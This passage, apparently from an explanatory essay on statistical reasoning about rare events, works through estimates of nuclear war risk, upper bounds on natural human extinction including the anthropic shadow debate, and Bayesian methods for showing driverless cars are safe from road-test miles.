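The best-known close call involved a Soviet submarine, B-59, during the Cuban missile crisis. American ships dropped small depth charges to force it to the surface, not knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to some accounts, its commander, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow a launch. In other accounts, Arkhipov calmed Savitsky down and the submarine was never close to firing. Hellman considers about 25% a reasonable estimate of the risk from this incident,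 since one of the two officers wanted to use the weapon. The estimate assumes the more alarming account is correct and relies on a very small sample of two officers.

Estimates for the whole crisis vary just as much. President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk at 1 in 100. Hellman sets Bundy's figure aside, partly because the Americans did not know about the torpedoes or about the Soviet battlefield nuclear weapons already in Cuba. This is a fair reason to estimate the risk at more than 1 in 100, but it does not show how much more.

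In his later chapter, Hellman estimates the risk of a major nuclear war at about 1% a year, give or take a factor of three. He argues that 10% a year is too high because the world would then have had only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving the 66 years of deterrence that it has. He thinks 0.1% is too low because it would mean getting through about 1,000 years, and some 15 crises like the one in 1962, before a war became likely.

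The upper limit is sound if the rate is constant, but the lower limit depends on the disputed probability that such a crisis ends in war. With one such crisis in 66 years, a yearly risk of 0.1% means that 6.6% of them end in war. Bundy's estimate gives a yearly risk from such crises of about 0.015%. Even Kennedy's higher estimate gives only 0.76%, so a central estimate of 1% must include some risk from lesser crises.

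The false-alarm model has the same weakness at its last step. Barrett and colleagues knew of one case in which a false alarm led a leader to consider an immediate nuclear response. In 1995 Russia's warning system picked up a Norwegian research rocket, and Russia did not launch. With no launches in one trial, a uniform prior gives a mean launch probability of 1 in 3, with a 95% credible interval from 1% to 84%. The Jeffreys prior gives a mean of 1 in 4, and Beta(0.01, 0.01) gives about 1 in 100. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their method's shortcomings may be most obvious at this step.

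Expert judgment has not made up for the sparse evidence. In 2024, Kwong and colleagues held three workshops with 36 experts, including skilled forecasters and nuclear specialists. The experts estimated how likely hypothetical crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths, were to escalate from one step to the next. The steps ranged from 100 more deaths to a nuclear attack on a US state. For one crisis with China, estimates of the probability of such an attack differed by a factor of 10^20, from roughly 1 in 10 to roughly 1 in 10^21.

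Part of this disagreement comes from multiplying probabilities. If one person gives each of five steps a 10% chance and another gives each step 1%, their estimates for the whole path are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 billion, a 100,000-fold difference. The experts also disagreed about the path itself. Most were quite sure how a crisis would escalate, but between them they named at least five different paths as the most likely for every crisis.

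Such models may still be useful for comparing policies. Barrett and colleagues estimated that if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. An error in the launch probability would affect both figures in much the same way.

### Two readings of October 1962

A crisis that ended peacefully can be a reason to worry more about nuclear war or to worry less. Baum and colleagues contrast Kenneth Waltz, who argued that deterrence makes the probability of nuclear war almost zero, with Scott Sagan, who replied that accidents, false alarms and unintended escalation could still cause one. Both sides can cite the Cuban missile crisis as evidence, Sagan's because it came close to war and Waltz's because the leaders stopped it.

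Getting through a nuclear crisis without war is, by itself, only weak evidence that such crises are well controlled. Suppose that crises like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 are either dangerous, with a 1 in 3 chance of war, or well controlled, with a 1 in 100 chance, and that the two possibilities are equally probable at first. The chance of getting through one without war is 67% if such crises are dangerous and 99% if they are well controlled. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.5 in favour of good control, which raises the probability of good control from 50% to 60%.

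How the crisis unfolded is further evidence. Suppose that if such crises are dangerous, half of those that end peacefully end that way only because one officer refused to launch, and that if they are well controlled, 1 in 20 do. If Arkhipov really did prevent a launch, his refusal is ten times more probable under the dangerous hypothesis. Together with survival, it raises the probability of that hypothesis to 87%.

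But historians have only conflicting accounts of what happened aboard Arkhipov's submarine. If a story like his had a 50% chance of emerging even without a close call, the likelihood ratio from hearing it falls from 10 to 1.4. That nearly offsets the evidence from survival and brings the probability back to 49%. These inputs are invented, but they show how much the estimate depends on that one incident.

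A crisis also raises the estimated rate of crises, whatever its outcome. With a flat prior, the first crisis in 66 years doubles that rate from 1 in 66 to 2 in 66 a year. Surviving it lowers the average chance of war per crisis only from 17% to 14%, so the estimated yearly risk of war from such crises rises from 0.26% to 0.42%. On these assumptions, learning of a crisis that ended well should still make people more worried.

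The absence of nuclear war since 1945 would be stronger evidence that the risk is low if many similar crises had tested the same safeguards, but nuclear crises differ from one another far more than shuttle launches do.

### Whether the rate is constant

The risk of nuclear war has varied from year to year. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis accounted for more than 10% of the total risk over 66 years, although it made up only 0.13% of that period. He still uses a constant rate, because nobody knows when the next such month will come.

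This argument supports an average over several decades better than it supports an estimate for next year. Suppose that one year in 15 carries a 10% risk and the others carry 0.3%. The average is just under 1%, but someone who knows which kind of year it is should use 10% or 0.3%. Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, makes this kind of adjustment by comparing the risk to Russian roulette, with the trigger pulled once every fifteen years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and once a year during the war. The absence of nuclear use since the invasion is only weak evidence against his estimate, because the chance of surviving four pulls of a six-chamber revolver, spun before each pull, is 48%.

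American intelligence agencies seem to have thought the danger was real. Kwong and colleagues cite the journalist Bob Woodward, who reported that in autumn 2022 the agencies saw a 50% chance of Russian nuclear use if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn 2026) gives the same probability but ties it to a Ukrainian threat to Crimea. The professional forecasters in Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35%. The two figures are compatible because they concern different events, and in both accounts the 50% applied only if Russia faced a particular defeat.

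Several recent changes could have raised the risk. Bunn lists the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025, the first large-scale air, missile and drone combat between nuclear-armed states. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) warned that the world's stock of about 12,241 nuclear weapons was about to grow, and that limits on the American and Russian arsenals would lapse in February 2026 unless the two countries extended them. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis.

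An analyst can't turn any of this into a new rate from the record alone. Ten reactor meltdowns were enough to test whether the risk had changed over time, but a record without events has no trend to fit. The analyst can only make a judgement, for example that the coming decade is twice as dangerous as the average one, and double the estimated rate accordingly.

### Recent surveys

*Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke et al., 2026), a report for the Atlantic Council, describes a survey of 447 foreign-policy and forecasting experts in late 2025. Of these, 78% expected no use of nuclear weapons in the next ten years, up from 52% a year earlier. This does not imply a 22% chance of nuclear use, because every respondent could have expected none while putting the chance at 11%, as the time-invariant rule does. One more year without nuclear use cannot explain the change in responses, since it moves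 Laplace's estimate only from 1/82 to 1/83. The experts may have become less worried about Ukraine, or different people may have answered.

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, for the probability that a nuclear catastrophe would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, according to the Belfer Center's abstract for an October 2025 Harvard seminar, *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*. Spread over 21 years, these estimates come to about 0.24% and 0.05% a year.

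A single weapon used on a battlefield would end the 81-year record without killing 10 million people, so the chance of any nuclear use must be higher than these figures. If one in three uses grew into a catastrophe of that size, the experts' figure would imply a yearly chance of nuclear use of about 0.7%, and the superforecasters' about 0.14%. Laplace's 1.2% is above both, and the corrected estimate of 0.55% is between them. But the one-in-three figure is a guess about escalation, a subject on which Kwong and colleagues found little agreement.

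## Human extinction from natural causes

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, so its survival is a zero-event record about 2,500 times as long as the one for nuclear war. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this record to put an upper bound on the yearly chance of human extinction from natural causes. Survival is evidence about all natural hazards at once, including undiscovered ones, whereas adding up the risks from known hazards, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, might leave something out.

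Humanity's long history of survival is unusual evidence because nobody could observe that their own species had died out. Some researchers have argued that this history therefore does not prove safety.

### Bounds from survival

If humans face a constant extinction rate of m per year, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−mt). At a rate of 1 in a million, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is 82%. At 1 in 10,000, it is about 1 in 500 million.

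Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compared each rate with a negligible one, 1 in 100 million a year, at which survival so far would have been almost certain. They asked how high the rate must be to make survival ten times less probable than that, or a million times less probable. Setting e^(−mt) equal to 1/10 and then to 1/1,000,000 gives

m = ln(10) / 200,000, or about 1 in 87,000 a year

m = ln(1,000,000) / 200,000, or about 1 in 14,000 a year

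"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" (2019) concludes from humanity's survival for at least 200,000 years that the risk of extinction from natural causes is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. If the risk were 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be about 1 in 10, and if it were 1 in 14,000, the chance would be less than 1 in a million. The Rule of Three sets the bound where the chance of survival is about 1 in 20, which here gives a risk of 1 in 67,000 a year.

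Starting the record earlier tightens the bounds in proportion.

| Start of the record | Years survived | Rate is probably below | Rate is almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Emergence of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

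The last row needs care because a genus can outlive its species. *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* both died out during those 2 million years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite a median lifespan of about 620,000 years for hominin species, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. If the extinction rate is constant, those medians imply yearly risks of 1 in 890,000 and 1 in 1.4 million. Both are below the bound of 1 in 870,000, though the first is only slightly below it.

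The rate doesn't have to be constant for any of this. If it varied, the same formula limits its average over the period.

### What a prior adds

All these bounds compare likelihoods, so a prior is needed to turn them into probabilities about the true extinction rate. Survival is ten times less probable at a rate of 1 in 87,000 than at a negligible rate, but this does not mean there is a 10% chance that the true rate is higher than 1 in 87,000.

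A flat prior, Gamma(1, 0), becomes Gamma(1, 200,000) after 200,000 years without extinction. The posterior probability that the annual extinction rate exceeds m is then e^(−mt), where t is 200,000 years. This is also the likelihood of surviving t years at rate m. With this prior, the probability that the rate exceeds 1 in 87,000 per year is therefore 10%, but other priors give different probabilities.

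| Prior | Posterior mean | Chance that the rate is above 1 in 87,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 in 200,000 | 10% |
| Equal probability for each tenfold range from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1.1 million | 0.6% |
| One extinction in 556,000 years, from other mammals | 1 in 756,000 | 0.02% |

The mammal prior uses 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, the highest of several estimates that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite. It is the most informative of the three priors. It probably overstates the risk to humans slightly, because humans are numerous, widespread and able to eat many kinds of food.

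The bound of 1 in 14,000 holds under almost any prior, but the bound of 1 in 87,000 depends partly on the choice of prior. Someone who started out 90% sure that the rate was 1 in 87,000, and gave the other 10% to a negligible rate, would still give 1 in 87,000 a probability of 47% after counting the whole record. If they had started with 1 in 14,000 instead, the probability of that rate would have fallen from 90% to about 1 in 110,000.

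### The argument that survival is no evidence

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, rejected this kind of inference. They were concerned with events that would sterilise a planet or worse. One is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Their argument has four steps:

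1. Life on Earth has survived for nearly 4 billion years.
2. Observers can exist only in places that have escaped destruction so far.
3. Observers will therefore find that their own planet has survived, however common catastrophes are.
4. So the survival of their planet cannot show them that catastrophes are rare.

On this view, humanity's survival does not even rule out that vacuum decay sterilises a typical region of space every 10,000 years and that Earth has been extremely lucky. This is an observation selection effect, a limit on what observers can see that arises because they can exist only under certain conditions.

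Tegmark and Bostrom avoided observer selection bias by using the date of Earth's formation, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If catastrophes were frequent, few regions of space would last that long, and almost all observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. They took a model of when habitable planets form and reduced the number at each date by the fraction that catastrophes would have removed. If catastrophes came more often than once in 2.5 billion years on average, fewer than 5% of observers would live on a planet that formed as late as Earth did. For an average of once in 1.1 billion years, the figure is 0.1%. They therefore put the rate below about one per billion years, a far tighter limit than any from human fossils. This limit covers only catastrophes that would permanently sterilise the planet and are unrelated to human activity.

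Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, extended the worry to disasters that people might survive, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. Ćirković had sketched the idea in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), with the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs as his example. Only an impact within a narrow range of sizes would have led to humans living today, so humans were bound to find one of about that size in their past.

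The model in the 2010 paper has two numbers. P is the chance that a catastrophe happens in some past period, and Q is the chance that humanity survives it. Given that humans exist today, Bayes' rule puts the probability that the catastrophe happened at

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

With P at 1/2 and Q at 1/10, this comes to 1/11. Survivors therefore tend to find fewer catastrophes in their past than the true risk would normally produce. Ćirković and colleagues infer that forecasts based on that past will underestimate the danger, in this example by a factor of 5.5. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the histories that nobody could have survived to observe.

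The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. For events certain to kill everyone, they write, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They apply this to a well-known argument that particle colliders are safe because higher-energy cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon for billions of years. Evidence from elsewhere avoids the problem. For example, astronomers can estimate the chance that a passing star will throw Earth out of its orbit by surveying nearby stars, without relying on Earth's history.

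### How long observers take to arise

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to measure the effect of the objection. Early humans could not date fossils or calculate extinction rates. If those abilities take a long time to develop, anyone who has them will find that their species has survived for a long time. The researchers therefore recalculated the likelihood assuming that humans had survived long enough to become such observers, using four models of how that happens.

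In the simplest model, a single lucky change, such as a mutation that allows complex language, has the same chance of happening every year. In another, that chance rises over time, perhaps because populations grow. In a third, several such changes must happen in sequence. In the last, a fixed number of years must pass, and chance plays no part.

The bound stays nearly the same even if the single lucky change is very rare. Suppose the change takes a million years on average but a species typically lasts only 1,000. Nearly all such species die out before they produce an observer. The few that succeed do so unusually early, after about 1,000 years on average, so their observers find a short record of survival. A record of 200,000 years is therefore still strong evidence against such a high extinction rate.

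The correction multiplies the likelihood by at most 1 + mt, however rare the single change is. The bound of 1 in 87,000 loosens to about 1 in 51,000, and the bound of 1 in 14,000 loosens to about 1 in 12,000.

More steps weaken the evidence more, because they make early observers rarer. The table shows the probability that observers facing an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 a year would have a record of at least 200,000 years. In the rows with chance steps, each step is very slow.

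| How observers arise | Probability of a record this long |
|---|---|
| No correction | 1 in a million |
| One chance step | 1 in 67,000 |
| Three chance steps | 1 in 1,800 |
| Sixteen chance steps | 77% |
| A fixed 200,000 years | 100% |

In the fixed-time model, the likelihood is e^(−m(t − τ)), where m is the extinction rate, t is how long humanity has survived, and τ is the time needed to produce observers. Only the years after τ count as evidence. If τ is 200,000 years, no such years remain, because every species that produces observers has survived that long, whatever the risk. The other models remove the upper bound on m only if they require so many steps to produce observers, or the chance of producing them rises so steeply over time, that they closely resemble the fixed-time model.

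Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such models implausible. They calculate that with sixteen steps, the chance of observers appearing within 10,000 years is below one in a trillion, which seems too confident a claim about cultural evolution. They also note that signs of modern behaviour, including artwork and advanced tools, appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This gap of more than 100,000 years between communities suggests that the timing was not fixed.

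Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also looked for evidence that does not depend on human survival. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. Supervolcanic eruptions are less reassuring, since a recent estimate puts them at one every 17,000 years. The paper says this rate exceeds its bound of 1 in 14,000 per year, but the rate is slightly lower. At the estimated rate, humans have lived through about a dozen eruptions, so most of them can't be very deadly.

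The largest eruption of the past 2 million years, at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago, may have nearly caused human extinction. Ćirković and colleagues cite a suggestion that it cut the human population to about 1,000. But archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after it, and most great apes show no population crash at that time. Humans could have studied the question even if chimpanzees had died out, so the chimpanzee record is much less subject to the selection effect.

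### Jack, Jill and the barking dog

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that no correction is needed. In his main example, one person lives on Earth in each generation. Before each generation there is a chance P of a supervolcanic eruption, and life survives each eruption with probability Q. Jack, who belongs to a late generation, knows Q and counts the eruptions in the geological record. Thomas says Jack should expect P to be close to the frequency he finds, as he would when estimating a coin's bias from many tosses.

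The opposing intuition comes from cases like Sarah's. She fishes with a net that has six-inch holes, so catching only fish longer than six inches is no evidence that the pond lacks small ones. Jack could not have found a fatal eruption in his past, so his record looks equally uninformative.

Thomas replies that Sarah has two pieces of evidence, her catch and the net. If she knew that someone had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, she could infer from the large holes that there were no small fish, even though she could not have caught one. Jack's position is more like this. Given that he lives in a late generation, it is no surprise that no eruption was fatal. But the existence of a late generation is strong evidence that fatal eruptions are rare.

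Thomas explains the mathematics with an example in which Jacob tosses a coin to estimate its chance of heads. Jacob's dog barks with a known probability when it sees heads, and this time it never barks. The silence suggests that there were few heads, but Jacob has already counted them. Given that number, the chance of silence doesn't depend on the coin's bias, so he can ignore the dog. Eruptions correspond to heads and fatal eruptions to barks, so once Jack has counted the eruptions, the fact that none was fatal is no further evidence about P.

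The cases still differ in that Jacob would have been around to hear a bark, while a fatal eruption would have prevented Jack's existence. To test whether this matters, Thomas adds Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. She studies Earth and learns everything that Jack knows about its eruptions. She could have discovered that life on Earth had ended, so she should estimate the eruption rate from the observed frequency without correcting for survivorship bias. Jack has the same facts. He also knows that he is Jack and not Jill, but that is no more likely under one eruption rate than another. Thomas concludes that the two should agree, because what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, even if they could not have had other evidence.

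### Two effects that cancel

An example shows the error in the factor of 5.5. Suppose that P is either 1/2 or 1/11 per period, that the two values are equally probable at first, and that humanity survives each eruption with probability 1/10. The record contains one eruption in 11 periods.

| Evidence | Probability if P is 1/2 | Probability if P is 1/11 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survived all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 281 to 1 for 1/11 |
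| There was one eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% | 3.9 to 1 for 1/2 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 to 1 for 1/11 |

Ćirković and colleagues are right about the middle row. Among survivors, one eruption in 11 periods is typical of a high risk, but survival itself is much stronger evidence for the low risk. Together, the eruption record and survival raise the probability that P is 1/11 from 50% to 98.6%.

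A calculation that ignores the anthropic shadow gives the same answer. The ordinary chance of exactly one eruption in 11 periods is 0.54% if P is 1/2 and 39% if P is 1/11, which is again a ratio of 72 to 1. The two effects always cancel because the chance of surviving a given number of eruptions is the same for every P.

Thomas makes the same criticism of the 2019 paper. Its corrected likelihood assumes that humans survived long enough to become observers, so it discards the evidence their survival provides. The full likelihood is e^(−mt) multiplied by the chance that a species becomes an observer within t years if it lasts that long. That chance doesn't depend on the extinction rate, so it drops out of every comparison between rates. The bound of 1 in 14,000 then holds even in the fixed-time model. If humans needed 200,000 years to develop science, the fact that they developed it shows that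 they survived that long.

For vacuum decay, treating survival as ordinary evidence gives a tighter bound than Tegmark and Bostrom's method, which uses Earth's age. The universe around us has lasted 13.7 billion years. If decay occurred more often than once every 4.5 billion years on average, the chance of it lasting this long would be below 5%. Their method gave a bound of 2.5 billion years at the same 5% level.

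### Reasoning about one's own existence

The reply fails if people should treat their own existence as certain from the start. Jonas Moss defended roughly that position in a comment on an earlier essay against the anthropic shadow. Suppose someone generates many worlds, throws away those without survivors and shows you one of the rest. Survival in that world is no evidence of low risk, because you would have seen a surviving world in any case.

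The essay *Against Anthropic Shadow* (Crisford, 2022) answers Moss's objection that survival is no evidence about a risk with a game of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. If survival is no evidence, the player should be indifferent about which gun to use in a second round. But players who keep the same gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while those who switch have about a 1 in 1,000 chance. Moss then withdrew the objection, conceding that it makes no sense to treat survival as certain when learning about a risk and as uncertain when deciding whether to take it.

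Philosophers have proposed more careful rules, and *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) describes the two main ones. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence for hypotheses that made it more likely, usually those with more people. With almost no evidence, this can make you very confident that the universe is crowded. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were drawn at random from some group of observers, and the answer can depend on which group you choose. This assumption also tends to favour hypotheses on which few people ever live, a result known as the doomsday argument.

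In a comment on a forum post by Rose (2024), also titled *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Trammell applied both rules to a planet that lasts at most two periods. The chance of extinction after the first period is either 1/2 or 1/10, with equal prior probability. For someone alive in the second period, both rules lower the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 36%, as ordinary updating does.

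Lukas Finnveden objected that the agreement depends on there being only one planet. With two planets that share the same unknown risk, the self-indication assumption still gives 36%, but self-sampling gives 38.5%. Trammell replied that the gap comes from the doomsday argument, which had already raised the self-sampling estimate in the first period. Under both rules, survival is still evidence of safety, whereas a true anthropic shadow would leave the probability at 50%. Finnveden found this convincing.

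Scott Alexander, another commenter, asked how the reply fits with the fact that most planets cannot support life. People do not conclude from Earth's mild climate that planets are usually habitable. Trammell answered that survival is evidence about Earth but a poor guide to other planets. This narrows the disagreement with Tegmark and Bostrom, who wrote about the average region of space. If the danger varies from place to place, Earth's history can show that Earth is safe even if most other places are not.

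Crisford identified two further conditions that are both needed for a full anthropic shadow to return. The number of inhabited planets must be very large, and people must compare themselves only with observers at the same stage of their planet's history. Some observers will then reach that stage however high the risk is, so reaching it is no evidence about the risk. But it is hard to say what counts as the same stage for an alien species, and Finnveden and Trammell knew of nobody who had argued for limiting the comparison to such a narrow group.

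Choosing the widest group has a milder effect. Suppose that very many planets share one annual extinction rate, m, that populations stay constant, and that people compare themselves with everyone who ever lives. The likelihood of living t years into history is then proportional to m × e^(−mt). With t = 200,000 and a flat prior on m, the posterior is Gamma(2, 200,000), and its mean doubles to 1 in 100,000. The chance that the rate is above 1 in 87,000 rises from 10% to 33%, but the chance that it is above 1 in 14,000 is only about 1 in 67,000.

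Thomas prefers that ordinary estimates of chance not depend on any of these rules, since estimating the chance of heads in a coin toss would then require a theory of how many people exist. Brewer and colleagues do use a form of self-sampling, and argue that the choice of group makes no substantive difference as long as the group is large enough. They leave a formal theory of that choice to later work.

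### Risks our ancestors did not face

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that the bounds apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined over human history. Survival through the Stone Age is no evidence about the risk from nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or artificial general intelligence, because none of them existed then.

Some hazards are only partly natural. A new disease can spread further by air travel than among scattered bands of hunters, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. The bounds on natural risk still help a little in judging these hazards. If the yearly chance of extinction from a natural disease is above 1 in 1,000, modern conditions must have multiplied the risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 if the bound from the genus *Homo* is right.

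Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that the risks people have created are much larger than the natural ones. They take President Kennedy's lower estimate of the odds of war in 1962, one in three, and suppose that 1 in 1,000 nuclear wars would end in human extinction. That gives a 1 in 3,000 chance of extinction for that year, more than four times their most cautious bound on the annual risk from all natural causes combined. The 1 in 1,000 figure is an assumption, and it can't be tested against humanity's 200,000 years of survival.

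## Road testing of driverless cars

Road crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so this comes to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without killing anyone to show that they were at least this safe.

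Their calculation is the Rule of Three with slightly more exact figures. At 95% confidence, it requires 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

That is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, measuring their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving over 400 years, with about 96 deaths. Injuries are much easier to study. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough.

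The benchmark also somewhat favors the cars, because the human death rate includes crashes involving alcohol, which make up 41% of fatal crashes. Excluding them would raise the required distance from 275 million miles to roughly 470 million.

Before a car goes on the road, its developers have run simulations, tested the parts and often added a separate safety system that can stop the car. An assessor can use this evidence to reduce the number of test miles required, but risks trusting it too much.

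### Conservative Bayesian inference

An ordinary informative prior assigns a probability to every possible death rate, and nobody has beliefs that detailed. In the contrast agent example, two priors that matched the same two judgements gave estimates that differed by a factor of three. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced conservative Bayesian inference to deal with this problem. The assessor states only a few beliefs, and the analyst finds which prior consistent with them gives the least favourable result.

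Zhao, Robu and colleagues applied this to driverless cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). The assessor states how confident they are that the car has met an engineering goal, a death rate well below the one it has to demonstrate. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the rate is at most 1 death per billion miles, and the car then drives 100 million miles without a death. How confident can the assessor be that the rate is at most 1 death per 100 million miles?

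A record without deaths favours low rates, so the 90% of prior probability gains least from the record if it all lies at the top of its range, at exactly 1 in a billion. The other 10% lies above that rate. Any of this 10% between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 million would count in the car's favour, so the worst prior puts it all above 1 in 100 million, but only just above, because the miles without a death would count heavily against much higher rates.

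Only two possible rates remain. Write θ for the prior confidence, ε for the goal, p for the rate to be demonstrated and n for the number of miles. Bayes' rule gives

confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n / (θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n)

and in the example this is

0.9 × e^(−0.1) / (0.9 × e^(−0.1) + 0.1 × e^(−1)) = 95.7%

Every other prior that fits the assessor's belief gives at least 95.7%. Reaching 95% takes 83 million miles, compared with about 300 million under the Rule of Three.

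For the case of no deaths, the formula matches Zhao and colleagues' theorem. They used the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and a goal 100 times lower. To reach a posterior probability of 95%, they needed 69 million miles with 90% prior confidence and 476 million with 10%. The formula gives the same figures. The comparison with 275 million is loose because Kalra and Paddock's 95% is a frequentist confidence level, not a posterior probability.

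### How much the miles add

The assessor's odds start at 9 to 1 and end at 22 to 1. The 100 million miles contributed a likelihood ratio of only about 2.5, so most of the final confidence came from the prior. An assessor whose prior was already 95% would need no road testing to reach that level.

The table gives the confidence that the death rate is at most 1 in 100 million miles, for different amounts of prior confidence in the goal of 1 in a billion.

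| Miles without a death | Flat prior | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 18% | 12% | 54% | 91.5% |
| 100 million | 63% | 21% | 71% | 95.7% |
| 300 million | 95% | 62% | 94% | 99.3% |
| 500 million | 99.3% | 91% | 98.9% | 99.9% |

The method prevents an assessor from relying on unjustified details of a prior, but it gives no protection if the 90% is too high. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest basing that figure on how many similar systems, checked in the same way, turned out to have no safety faults after long use. They think high confidence is best justified for simple safety systems without machine learning, because engineers can verify those by established methods.

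A backup of this kind still has to notice the danger, which on a public road can be nearly as hard as driving. Even careful assessments made before operation can be badly wrong, and Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples. For a new kind of car, 50% seems easier to defend than 90%, and it leads to only 71% after 100 million miles.

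No number of clean miles can show that the rate is below the goal of 1 in a billion, because the assessor has not said how the 90% belief is spread below that goal. The worst prior also depends on the question. After 10 million clean miles, the prior that minimises confidence in the target gives an expected rate of 1.8 deaths per billion miles, but another prior that fits the same 90% belief gives 4.9. An analyst who reused the first prior to estimate deaths would be too optimistic, much as a cautious false-positive rate understated Casey's chance of being ill.

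### Testing the parts separately

Engineers can also reduce testing by measuring components separately. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assessed a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In a simplified example, a car has three sensors and brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. Laplace's rule gives miss probabilities of 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that two or more miss the same pedestrian is 1.1 in 100,000. Getting the same estimate by testing the car as a whole would take about 100,000 encounters instead of 1,000.

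The saving depends on the sensors failing independently, as it did for the diesel generators at Fukushima. If low sun or heavy rain blinded two sensors in 1 encounter in 1,000, the chance of missing a pedestrian would be about 90 times higher. Using a camera, a radar and a laser scanner makes such joint failures less likely, and BMW's framework includes a separate analysis of them.

### After one death

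Suppose one person dies during the 100 million miles. A single death is very improbable if the rate is tiny, so the worst prior now puts the 90% at the bottom of its range instead of the top. Zhao and colleagues set the bottom at 1 death in 10^15 miles, because a tyre or an engine could fail even if the software were perfect. The assessor's confidence falls from 95.7% to about 1 in 400,000. To bring it back to 95%, the cars would have to drive a total of 1.7 billion miles with no second death, compared with about 470 million under a flat prior.

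Most of this drop comes from the figure of 10^15, which had no effect while the record was clean. If the assessor could rule out rates below 1 in 10 billion, confidence after the death would be 19%, and 540 million miles would restore it to 95%. The prior that was worst for the clean record would have left confidence at 69%. A developer should therefore justify the lower limit before testing starts, when nobody has a reason to dispute it.

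Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, defend picking the worst prior after seeing the data, which may seem like cheating. They argue that nobody has to believe this prior, but someone with the same stated beliefs could have held it in advance, and that person's doubts would be reasonable.

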